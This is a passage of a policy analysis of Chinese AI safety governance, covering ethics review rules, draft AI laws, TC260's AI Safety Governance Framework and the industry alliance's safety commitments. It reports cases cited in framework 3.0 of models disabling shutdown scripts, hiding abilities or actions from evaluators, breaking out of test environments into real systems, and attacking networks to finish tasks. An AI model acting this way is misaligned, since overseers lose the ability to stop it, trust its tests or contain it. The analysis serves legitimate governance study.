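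Suppose a company wants to develop an AI system that would run part of a power grid with little supervision. It submits the project to its ethics committee for review or pays an outside service centre to review it. If the project counts as high-risk, it needs a second review by experts. A service centre may carry out either review, but not both for the same project.

The August 2025 draft came with a list of activities that need the second review. According to Mondaq's summary, these are systems that merge humans with machines, systems that steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems. The power-grid project would probably belong in the last group. Under the draft, reviewers would also look at bias, model robustness and how developers keep logs. Logs are relevant to loss of control because nobody can reconstruct what a system did without a record.

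For frontier AI, the most valuable feature of the measures is that ethics review comes before the work. The review applies to research institutes as well as companies. On paper, this closes part of the gap that the Interim Measures left open.

In practice, the first reviewer will often be the developer's own committee, whose members may be reluctant to stop a project their employer depends on. The draft list also did not mention training unusually capable general-purpose models. A laboratory could argue that its next model is a tool for writing text and code, and that autonomy becomes an issue only when a customer builds an agent with it. Reviewers could reject this argument, but the list would not require them to.

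Much will depend on standards that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write for ethics risk assessment, review procedures and the skills that reviewers need. CAICT has also signalled that it may set up its own review centre, which would then apply standards that CAICT had helped to write.

### The general AI law

China's government was working towards an AI law before the plenum gave it a mandate. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would prepare such a law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) on an early expert proposal. Three groups of legal scholars have since published drafts. None has official status, but they show which ideas are available to the people who will write the actual law.

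Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a group at the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a draft AI law of around 30 pages. The lead drafters, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, later wrote an article in *Science* with colleagues including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argued for simpler and more consistent rules, possibly in a single AI law. They approved of exempting scientific research and the release of open models from most regulation, but recognised that misuse of open models could lead to "extreme risks". They recommended more caution for frontier models and wanted Chinese developers to give better evidence of their safety measures.

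On 9 April 2026 scholars at Nanjing University published a much shorter, 13-page draft. It is a "basic law" that would set principles and leave the detail to later regulations. Chen Kun, its lead author, has proposed accompanying it with separate laws on risk, innovation and public bodies' use of AI.

The Nanjing draft would ban some uses, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and classify others as high-risk, including those in critical infrastructure, courts and health care. The high-risk category also covers systems whose capacity for automated decisions, social mobilisation or spreading across borders could trigger "systemic risk". This category comes closer to addressing frontier AI than anything in the filing standard, because it is based on what a system can do as well as where people use it. But the listed capabilities do not include designing a pathogen or evading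 the system's operators.

Not everyone in the system wants a general law. In the same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* makes a milder argument, recommending rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. It also recommends eventually moving algorithm registration and security assessments from regulations into higher-level law.

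So far the legislature has taken the gradual route, which Colville calls "small incisions", after the Chinese term. One example is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. Another is the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that lawmakers reviewed in August 2026, which includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The legal guide Chambers described recent legislative work as a turn away from a standalone AI law.

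That description now looks doubtful. According to TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, the NDRC's spokesperson promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on the "AI Law". On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave more detail at a briefing on the Five-Year Plan. Caixin described what he promised as "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, which leaves some doubt about whether it will be one law or several.

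Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese account of the briefing, describes the plans most fully. The legislation would support data, computing power and algorithms and regulate important uses of AI. Safety standards and ethics guidelines would cover models from development to operation. Companies would get transition periods, and regulators would set up sandboxes for individual industries, where firms could experiment and correct mistakes under supervision. Officials would regularly review the rules and change those that no longer fit.

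In return, Wang said, developers and operators would have to manage risks better and openly disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The disclosure duty is the most important part of the plan for severe risks, because outsiders currently learn about a model's dangerous capabilities mostly when its developer chooses to publish them. The duty could change that if the law defines a safety risk broadly enough to include help with weapons or attempts to evade control. Báo Mới presents the standards as among the most complete guidance yet for preventing loss of control over powerful AI, which is generous given that officials have only announced them.

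The legislature's Standing Committee met that same week. On 6 November it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, Xinhua reported.

### How much of the mandate is binding?

Food safety is a fair comparison for AI, since the plenum put both in the same item. A working food safety system has binding standards, inspectors who can enter factories, and penalties for firms that violate the standards.

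China has something similar for AI-generated content. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* lists binding rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022, on synthetic voices and faces from early 2023, on generative AI from August 2023 and on the labelling of AI-generated material from September 2025. Most of these rules predate the plenum, so they can hardly be its results. In November 2026 the National Data Administration added draft guidance that tells AI companies to prevent output that endangers national security or departs from mainstream values. According to the Hong Kong news service ET Net, a company that has taken reasonable measures could cite them to reduce its legal liability.

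For catastrophic risks, much less of the mandate binds anyone outside the government. The Five-Year Plan and Article 20 assign work to officials. The ethics review measures require developers to hold a review but set no fixed limit on what a model may be able to do. A mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents would go further, and The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that drafting had begun.

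Officials have used nearly half the time the plenum gave them, mostly on plans and procedures. MIIT and its partners could make one significant change without waiting for the AI law, by adding the training of frontier models to the list of projects that need a second review under the ethics measures. They could do this if the final measures allow changes to the list, as the August 2025 draft did.

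## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

On 9 September 2024, less than two months after the plenum called for oversight of AI safety, the standards committee TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, as Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) reported. TC260 issued new versions in September 2025 and September 2026, both during the national Cybersecurity Week. It described AI escaping human control as a future possibility in version 1.0, but in version 3.0 it cites reports of models that have already refused to shut down.

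### Who writes it

The CAC guides the drafting and TC260 publishes the framework, but the lead drafters change between versions. The lead drafters of version 2.0 came from CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which worked with research institutes and companies, according to Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the acknowledgements included Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, counts 26 participating organisations.

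The Framework is therefore good evidence of what the CAC's experts and some of the largest developers can agree on, but weaker evidence of what the Party's leaders believe.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic. They note that TC260 released version 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and that version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. The framework may also be meant partly for foreigners. TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it publishes an official English translation of each version. The day after version 3.0 came out, a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about American warnings of AI catastrophe, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

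### From the Framework to standards

The Framework has no legal force. The CAC called it a "technical document" of TC260 when announcing version 2.0, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The Framework matters mostly because TC260 also writes the standards that regulators use.

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these standards, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, had taken effect by October. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary. They expect China to turn its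 guidance into binding rules much faster.

This route worked for the labelling standards, but they concern online content, which the CAC already regulated closely. It has worked less well for catastrophic risks. The national standard for filing came into force fourteen months after version 1.0 and still does not require tests for weapons or loss of control, although TC260 had warned of both.

Regulators can also use the Framework without waiting for a standard. In China Daily's interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. He thinks companies that adopt its recommendations may also win users' trust.

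The Framework can't give anyone a right of access. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that version 3.0 calls for developers to check safety during training but doesn't entitle independent evaluators to observe those checks.

### How it is organised

All three versions start with principles, then classify risks, list technical countermeasures and governance measures, and finish with guidelines for developers, service providers and users. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 also have appendices. The risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) fall into three classes:

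- *Inherent risks* come from flaws in the technology, such as invented facts, poisoned training data and unreliable safety mechanisms.
- *Application risks* arise when people use or misuse AI. They include cyberattacks, hijacked agents and robots that injure someone.
- *Derived risks* are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. TC260 also puts AI escaping human control here.

Version 1.0 had only the first two classes, although Geopolitechs says it had all three. Loss of control was the last item under "ethical risks", a subgroup of application risks.

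Version 3.0 can put different stages of a single incident in different classes. A model that deceives its testers is an inherent risk, an agent that attacks a network on its own initiative is an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether is a derived risk. Separating them makes some sense, because each class has its own countermeasures and different people can act on them. For instance, a developer can retrain a deceptive model, and a company that uses an agent can limit the agent's access to networks.

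The list of inherent risks also includes foreign export controls. TC260 complains that certain countries use technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips and software, which is a real problem for Chinese companies but not a flaw in AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To address this risk, it told developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. It also said providers should remove features that people could abuse and get better at tracing what customers use their systems for.

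Tracing is possible when customers use a model through the developer's servers. It is nearly impossible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

In the governance measures of version 1.0, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a certain threshold, as well as systems used in particular industries. It gave no figure for the threshold. Developers would have to protect registered systems throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. Unlike filing, registration would have covered a powerful model inside a laboratory.

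By version 3.0, the drafters described a fuller division of labour. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), government bodies write rules and standards and monitor risks, while companies have the main responsibility and must build safety into every step from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the broadcaster that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks.

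That system is not finished. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Guardrails are meant to stop a model from helping with a weapon, so this is a large gap for an official to admit in the week of the launch.

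### The three versions compared

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CBRN misuse** | AI could help non-experts make weapons; developers should exclude sensitive training data | Adds that extremists could get weapons knowledge through models that look up documents | Calls for work on agreed norms for catastrophic risks in general |
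| **Loss of control** | A future risk, listed under ethics | A governance principle; people keep the final decision, with emergency stops | Also a present risk, with reported cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |
| **Open-weight models** | Flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Adds that criminals could train malicious models from open ones | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
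| **AI agents** | No risk category of their own | No risk category of their own | Their own category and a nine-page appendix on managing them |
| **Grading of risk** | Proposed, along with registration above a capability threshold | Three factors: application, level of intelligence and scale | The same factors, with five levels and detailed rules for each industry |

Sheehan and Singer regard the weapons passage in version 2.0 as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training takes in dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both civilian and military uses). Version 1.0 had already told developers to exclude weapons data. Version 2.0 added a warning about retrieval, where a model looks up outside documents while answering. Filtering the training data gives little protection here, because the dangerous information may be in those documents.

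Sheehan and Singer are also unimpressed by version 2.0's measures on open models. TC260 recognised that criminals could adapt these models, but proposed only to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread. In version 3.0 the committee also criticises closed models, arguing that their developers set the safety rules alone and that outsiders can hardly audit them.

The Framework also still covers political risks, which in version 3.0 include threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity, according to OhmyNews. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and couldn't tell from the text how the Party ranked them, but they expect content control to remain its top priority.

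### Grading a water system

Version 1.0 said that regulators should grade AI systems but gave little guidance on how to do so. Version 2.0 introduced a grading method. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, treats the method as one of version 2.0's two main changes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where and how widely people use the system, and on how intelligent it is. The company or regulator then chooses safety measures to match the grade.

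Suppose a city's water company wants an AI agent to set the chlorine dose at its treatment plants. Its staff could work through the factors like this:

- **Application:** Water supply is critical infrastructure, and a wrong dose could make people ill. This pushes the grade up.
- **Level of intelligence:** An agent that recommends a dose to an engineer is less worrying than one that plans ahead and changes the dose itself at three in the morning.
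- **Scale:** A trial at one plant might affect 20,000 people. Using the agent across the city might affect eight million.

The trial would get a lower grade than the full system, even if the software were identical. For the full system, the company might install a circuit breaker that cuts the agent off when readings look wrong, and require an engineer to approve any large change. TC260 recommends both kinds of safeguard in version 2.0. It leaves sector regulators to adapt the method, so the water regulator would decide what each grade requires.

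This grading method makes sense for a water system but suits frontier AI less well. In the month before release, a leading developer's most capable model would have a level of intelligence as high as any in the country. But only a few dozen researchers would be using it, for experiments, so it would score low on scale and probably on application too. The model would get a middling grade if regulators averaged the factors, but a top grade if they went by the highest one.

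The second approach is safer, because a model with few users could still copy itself to an outside server or help one of them design a pathogen. Sheehan and Singer found the method in version 2.0 rather high-level, which leaves questions like this to the formal grading standard.

### Models that resist control

Version 1.0 addressed loss of control in a single sentence, in which TC260 warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". In September 2026, Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, still attributed the warnings about resources, copying and power to the framework, without naming a version.

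In version 3.0, TC260 describes resource acquisition more concretely and lists it among the inherent risks of models. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. This account requires only that the model pursue its task too single-mindedly, not that it be self-aware or want power, so the risk is easier to test for.

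A box in the text gives three kinds of example, which the drafters take from industry reports without naming the models:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Others noticed that they were being evaluated, and then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better result.
- There were also models that broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems outside it.

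TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. Unreliable tests are a problem for China's own regulators, because a model that detects a filing test could behave well only until the test ends.

A second box covers agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. TC260 says that an agent with a legitimate task may decide to attack a network to complete it, and that in severe cases this could cause large incidents without warning.

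In the preface, TC260 sees signs that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, meaning that better models help to build still better ones. It asks whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can foresee and control. The committee says this more distant danger needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), but doesn't predict that it will happen.

In the principles of version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, it had added risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). Version 3.0 also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same functions Xi listed in April 2025.

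The most practical material is in the appendix on agents. As OhmyNews describes it, each agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. Ending those processes is also a modest precaution against self-copying, since someone has to check whether anything is left behind. A mandatory standard on agent safety, now being drafted, could require steps like these.

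### Why CAICT ranked loss of control lower

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had been less concerned ten months earlier. In a 58-page report on AI safety published on 24 November 2025 and summarised by AI Safety in China, it accepted that AI could become self-aware and escape control, but gave this "medium-low" priority.

CAICT based that ranking on how severe the harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the underlying technology was. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence scored very high on severity, but CAICT thought it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked one step higher, as a medium priority, because they are likely and the technology already exists, even though they do far less damage.

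The method tends to underrate new dangers. Loss of control seemed unlikely in the near term mainly because the technology was immature, so scoring both likelihood and maturity partly counts the same point twice. The method also gives no special weight to irreversible harm. A company can fix a chatbot after a data leak, but there may be no chance to recover from a serious loss of control.

There is a case for CAICT's "medium-low" rating, because a body that tests models has limited staff and has to set priorities. CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

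CAICT focused its own testing on cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and rated two of them high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced methods to get around their safeguards.

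These figures are much stronger than CAICT's evidence on self-awareness, which was a case of AI agents communicating in a non-human language, since two programs can exchange data in an unfamiliar code without being aware of anything.

The report contained nothing on CBRN weapons, which surprised AI Safety in China because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

CAICT's ranking is probably out of date. Concordia AI reported that CAICT's February 2026 benchmark added deception and loss of control. By September, TC260 was citing cases of models resisting shutdown, and under CAICT's method, reported cases should raise the score for likelihood. The two are not fully comparable, however, because CAICT was ranking the danger from a future general intelligence, while TC260's examples involve existing models that misbehaved during particular tasks.

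### Human survival at the World Internet Conference

In the same month as the CAICT report, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference used much stronger language. The CAC organises the conference, China's most prominent internet governance forum. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributions from about 40 experts in China and abroad.

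They warned that advanced AI threatened strategic stability, international security "and even human survival", according to AI Safety in China. They covered CBRN misuse and the loss of control that could come as AI approaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their main complaint was that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border testing of frontier models. They proposed a system centred on the United Nations, with shared testing tools and joint restrictions on AI in fields related to CBRN weapons and missiles. In an emergency, agreed protocols could suspend dangerous experiments and stop a model's deployment.

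The CAC's role gives the report some weight, but that weight is easy to overrate. Foreign experts helped write the report, so the phrase about human survival isn't purely Chinese. The experts also clearly went much further on AI safety than the politicians on stage. *AI Safety in China* found that the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

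On 27 November 2025, the State Council's information office published a more official text, a white paper on arms control. It described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". This appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger, according to AI Safety in China.

The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. The government is unlikely to worry about AI and nerve agents but not about AI and engineered viruses. It more likely mentioned AI and chemical weapons to publicize a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had just co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

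### How far the experts agree

TC260's drafters, CAICT and the conference's experts all accept that people could lose control of AI. They work with different parts of the state, so this is no longer a fringe view among Chinese specialists, and some regard the risk as central. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the treatment of extreme risks was among the most important changes in version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer report. Wang Yingchun works at Shanghai AI Lab, which had co-written its own framework for frontier risks two months earlier. He argued on the CAC's website that version 2.0 was meant partly to protect humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily.

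They agree much less on how urgent the problem is. One possible reason is that CAICT works for the ministry that promotes the AI industry, which gives it an incentive to rank distant dangers lower. But the difference may simply come from the kind of text each group was writing. TC260 could add loss of control to a list of some thirty risks without moving anything else down, and the conference's experts were arguing for international action, while CAICT had to rank the risks. Of the three texts, CAICT's is therefore the best evidence of how experts near the state would have used limited money and staff in late 2025.

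A few scholars want the state to go much further. Zhou Hui, who led one of the AI law drafts written by scholars, has argued that the State Council should have legal power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival.

In May 2026, Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but that the government had not settled its position. There has been some movement since. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. Two weeks later, TC260 included the same danger in version 3.0.

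## The industry alliance's AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

Seventeen of the companies that train China's AI models signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). This was three months after TC260 published the first version of its Framework. CAICT, the think tank that runs the alliance, drafted the text. Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

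### What the companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. To meet them, a company must do the following:

1. **Safety teams.** Name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up a specialised team to assess risks. The company also sets "risk baselines", takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models, and writes down how it will identify and reduce risks from development through to use.
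2. **Model testing.** Have experts red-team each model before it is released or updated, which means attacking it as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. For large models, the tests concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as industry, health care, finance and law.
3. **Data protection.** Find and deal with poisoned training data, encrypt business data, and stop the model from leaking trade secrets or users' files.
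4. **Infrastructure security.** Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, simulate break-ins regularly, and prepare an emergency plan that makes clear who is responsible for what.
5. **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where its limits are and what risks it carries.
6. **Safety research.** Study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and embodied AI (AI that controls robots), and share the findings.

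None of the six commitments mentions weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks or models that deceive their developers. The closest reference to loss of control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements" in Commitment VI, which follows bias and discrimination in a list of research topics. Under Commitment II, companies largely choose their own tests, so a developer could meet it by testing a model on thousands of questions about contract law and medicine but none about pathogens.

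In *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), Alex Colville connects the pledge's red-teaming with the question banks that companies prepare when filing a chatbot. A company that had already filed one could reuse those tests, and would then have met much of Commitment II before signing it.

The pledge also covers models that do not need filing. Signatories commit to red-teaming models they only release for download and to managing the risks of models still in development. But the pledge sets no deadlines, pass marks or penalties. The companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" without naming a particular body to carry it out.

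### Who signed, and who did not

The first signatories included most of the country's best-known developers:

- the technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine
- the model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- the cybersecurity company 360
- the state-owned operator China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

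Some signatories are easy to miss in the English list, where DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its registered name, Xiyu. ByteDance signed only through Volcano Engine, so the pledge may not cover the teams that train ByteDance's models.

The most notable companies that did not sign the pledge are Moonshot AI and StepFun. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mentions the pledge. According to China Daily, it also names four Chinese developers whose open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the best closed ones: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. Of these, only Moonshot had not signed. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo did sign a scientists' statement in July 2025 that called for verifiable red lines for AI.

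Five more companies signed that month, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi-Anxin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. The total was still 22 in January 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

Seven months before the Chinese pledge, 16 companies from several countries had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two are so similar, sometimes word for word. The table compares the Chinese pledge with the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

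| Subject | AIIA, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | AI models in general, with particular tests for large ones | Frontier models only |
| **Risk assessment** | Throughout development and deployment | The same, including before and during training "as appropriate" |
| **Limits on risk** | "Realistic" baselines | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, with reasons and examples |
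| **If a model exceeds the limit** | No stated consequence | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk below the threshold; otherwise do not develop or deploy |
| **Red-teaming** | By specialists, before release or update | By the company and by outsiders, for severe and novel threats |
| **Security** | Training data, business data and infrastructure | Unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) and insider threats |
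| **Open-source models** | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate clause |
| **Transparency** | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | The same subjects, plus a published safety framework and more detail for home governments |
| **Outside scrutiny** | By "all stakeholders" | Companies explain how outsiders take part, if they do |
| **Research** | Risks of new applications such as agents and robots | Societal risks of frontier models |

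The Chinese text is stronger on data and infrastructure, and it covers open-source releases, which matter more in China. The Seoul text is much stronger on what a company does when a model turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose a developer finds, a week before launch, that its new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and retraining doesn't fix the problem. If the developer signed the Seoul commitments and its own framework classes such help as an intolerable risk, it has promised not to release the model. Under the Chinese pledge, its safety team would record the risk and try to reduce it, and the company would mention it in the model's documentation, but it could still launch on schedule without breaking the pledge.

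Companies could come to treat the "risk baselines" in Commitment I as thresholds, but the pledge does not require them to publish the baselines or to stop when a model fails to meet them.

The Seoul promise has weaknesses too. Companies choose their own thresholds, may change their approach if they explain why, and face no penalty for ignoring the promise. But once a company has published a threshold, outsiders can at least compare it with the company's test results and its decision to release a model.

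Singer suggests that China avoided red lines because they looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to help the economy and was trying to restore its reputation after its crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, although CAICT did not avoid the subject entirely. When it asked signatories how they were carrying out the pledge, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two American documents that set such thresholds. Yet CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance left out the thresholds when it described the Seoul commitments, though it mentioned a promise to complete specified tests before release.

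Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first 16 Seoul signatories. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris. All three had also signed the Chinese pledge. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei signed only the Chinese one.

Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, while compliance elsewhere was patchy. MiniMax and 01.AI had little time before Paris, but by October eight months had passed since the summit.

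The Chinese pledge may matter more as a first draft of regulation. According to Singer, AIIA working groups made recommendations and issued an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and this work became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators build on this pledge in the same way, they will have to add thresholds, which it lacks.

### The July 2025 revision and disclosures

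CAICT then asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets, among other things, by 15 March 2025. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it published the answers on a website and presented a revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes.

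The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. In Commitment VI, the drafters added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", without naming any. They also removed the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", the last of which was the only phrase in the original that came close to addressing loss of control. A new Commitment VII covers international exchanges on safety and training people to use AI.

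The vagueness about misuse is odd, because Yu Xiaohui, who helped to present the text, warned of CBRN misuse at the same session.

Eighteen of the 22 signatories disclosed their practices. Only five of the 22 were new, so at least 13 of the 18 were original signatories. CAICT counts 43 practices in the disclosures, including the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. The 18 companies averaged fewer than three practices each, while the pledge has six parts.

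Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic, with little detail on individual companies. *AI State of Play* (2025), a note by the consultancy DGA Group, called the disclosures a notable step towards credibility but said it was still unclear how rigorous the commitments were. It expected that companies would have to give firmer evidence on CBRN risks, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, perhaps in system cards, the reports some developers publish on a model's tests and risks.

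The disclosures show that most signatories answered CAICT's request and were willing to describe their safety work in public. A company that has described its red team would also find it awkward to disband it. But descriptions of safety teams and testing methods do not show whether a team can delay a launch, what the tests found, or whether the company fixed the problems before release.

American companies' pledges have had similar problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments without waiting to be asked, and that outsiders should be able to verify the disclosures. The Chinese companies disclosed after CAICT asked them to, and their disclosures have not yet been verified. In its January 2026 report, CAICT proposed using sandboxes and working with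 third parties to ensure in future that the disclosures are true and that the measures work.

In the same report, CAICT uses Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to illustrate how a company sets its basic limits. Its example of criteria for frontier risks is OpenAI's framework, which covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomy. Chinese companies may have such criteria internally, but CAICT chose an American example even after spending months collecting their practices.

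### Were the pledges mostly talk?

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues asked whether CnAISDA showed a serious commitment to AI safety or was "mostly talk". They concluded that it had so far taken little substantive action on risks of global scale. Part of their evidence was that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments in July.

A reader replied beneath the article that this was "highly misleading". The reader said the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

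The revised text names the members of CnAISDA as its initiators. CnAISDA's founding members are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and the text comes with no list of companies. DeepSeek's absence from it therefore does not show that the company had backed away from its December 2024 promise. The five companies that joined in July signed the original commitments.

"Work plan" is a poor description of the July text, though. The text contains seven commitments, worded much like the original six, and calls them a "code of conduct". CAICT put its plan for follow-up work in the accompanying announcement, where it promised further disclosures and testing with the signatories. A foreign reader could easily have mistaken the text for a new pledge that some companies had declined to sign.

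The correction removes one piece of evidence against DeepSeek, but most of the criticism still holds. The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had not fulfilled them, and the disclosures remained generic. "Mostly talk" is a fair description of the pledge's effect on catastrophic risks up to that point, since nobody had shown that it had changed how a company tested or released a model. The phrase is less fair to CAICT, which had collected and published disclosures from most signatories within seven months.

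### CAICT's model evaluations

CAICT also tests models itself, which could provide better evidence than the companies' own descriptions. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and runs it through the AIIA with more than 30 organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, such as hiding instructions in text that a model reads. The original tests covered legal and political "red lines", data security, and social ethics.

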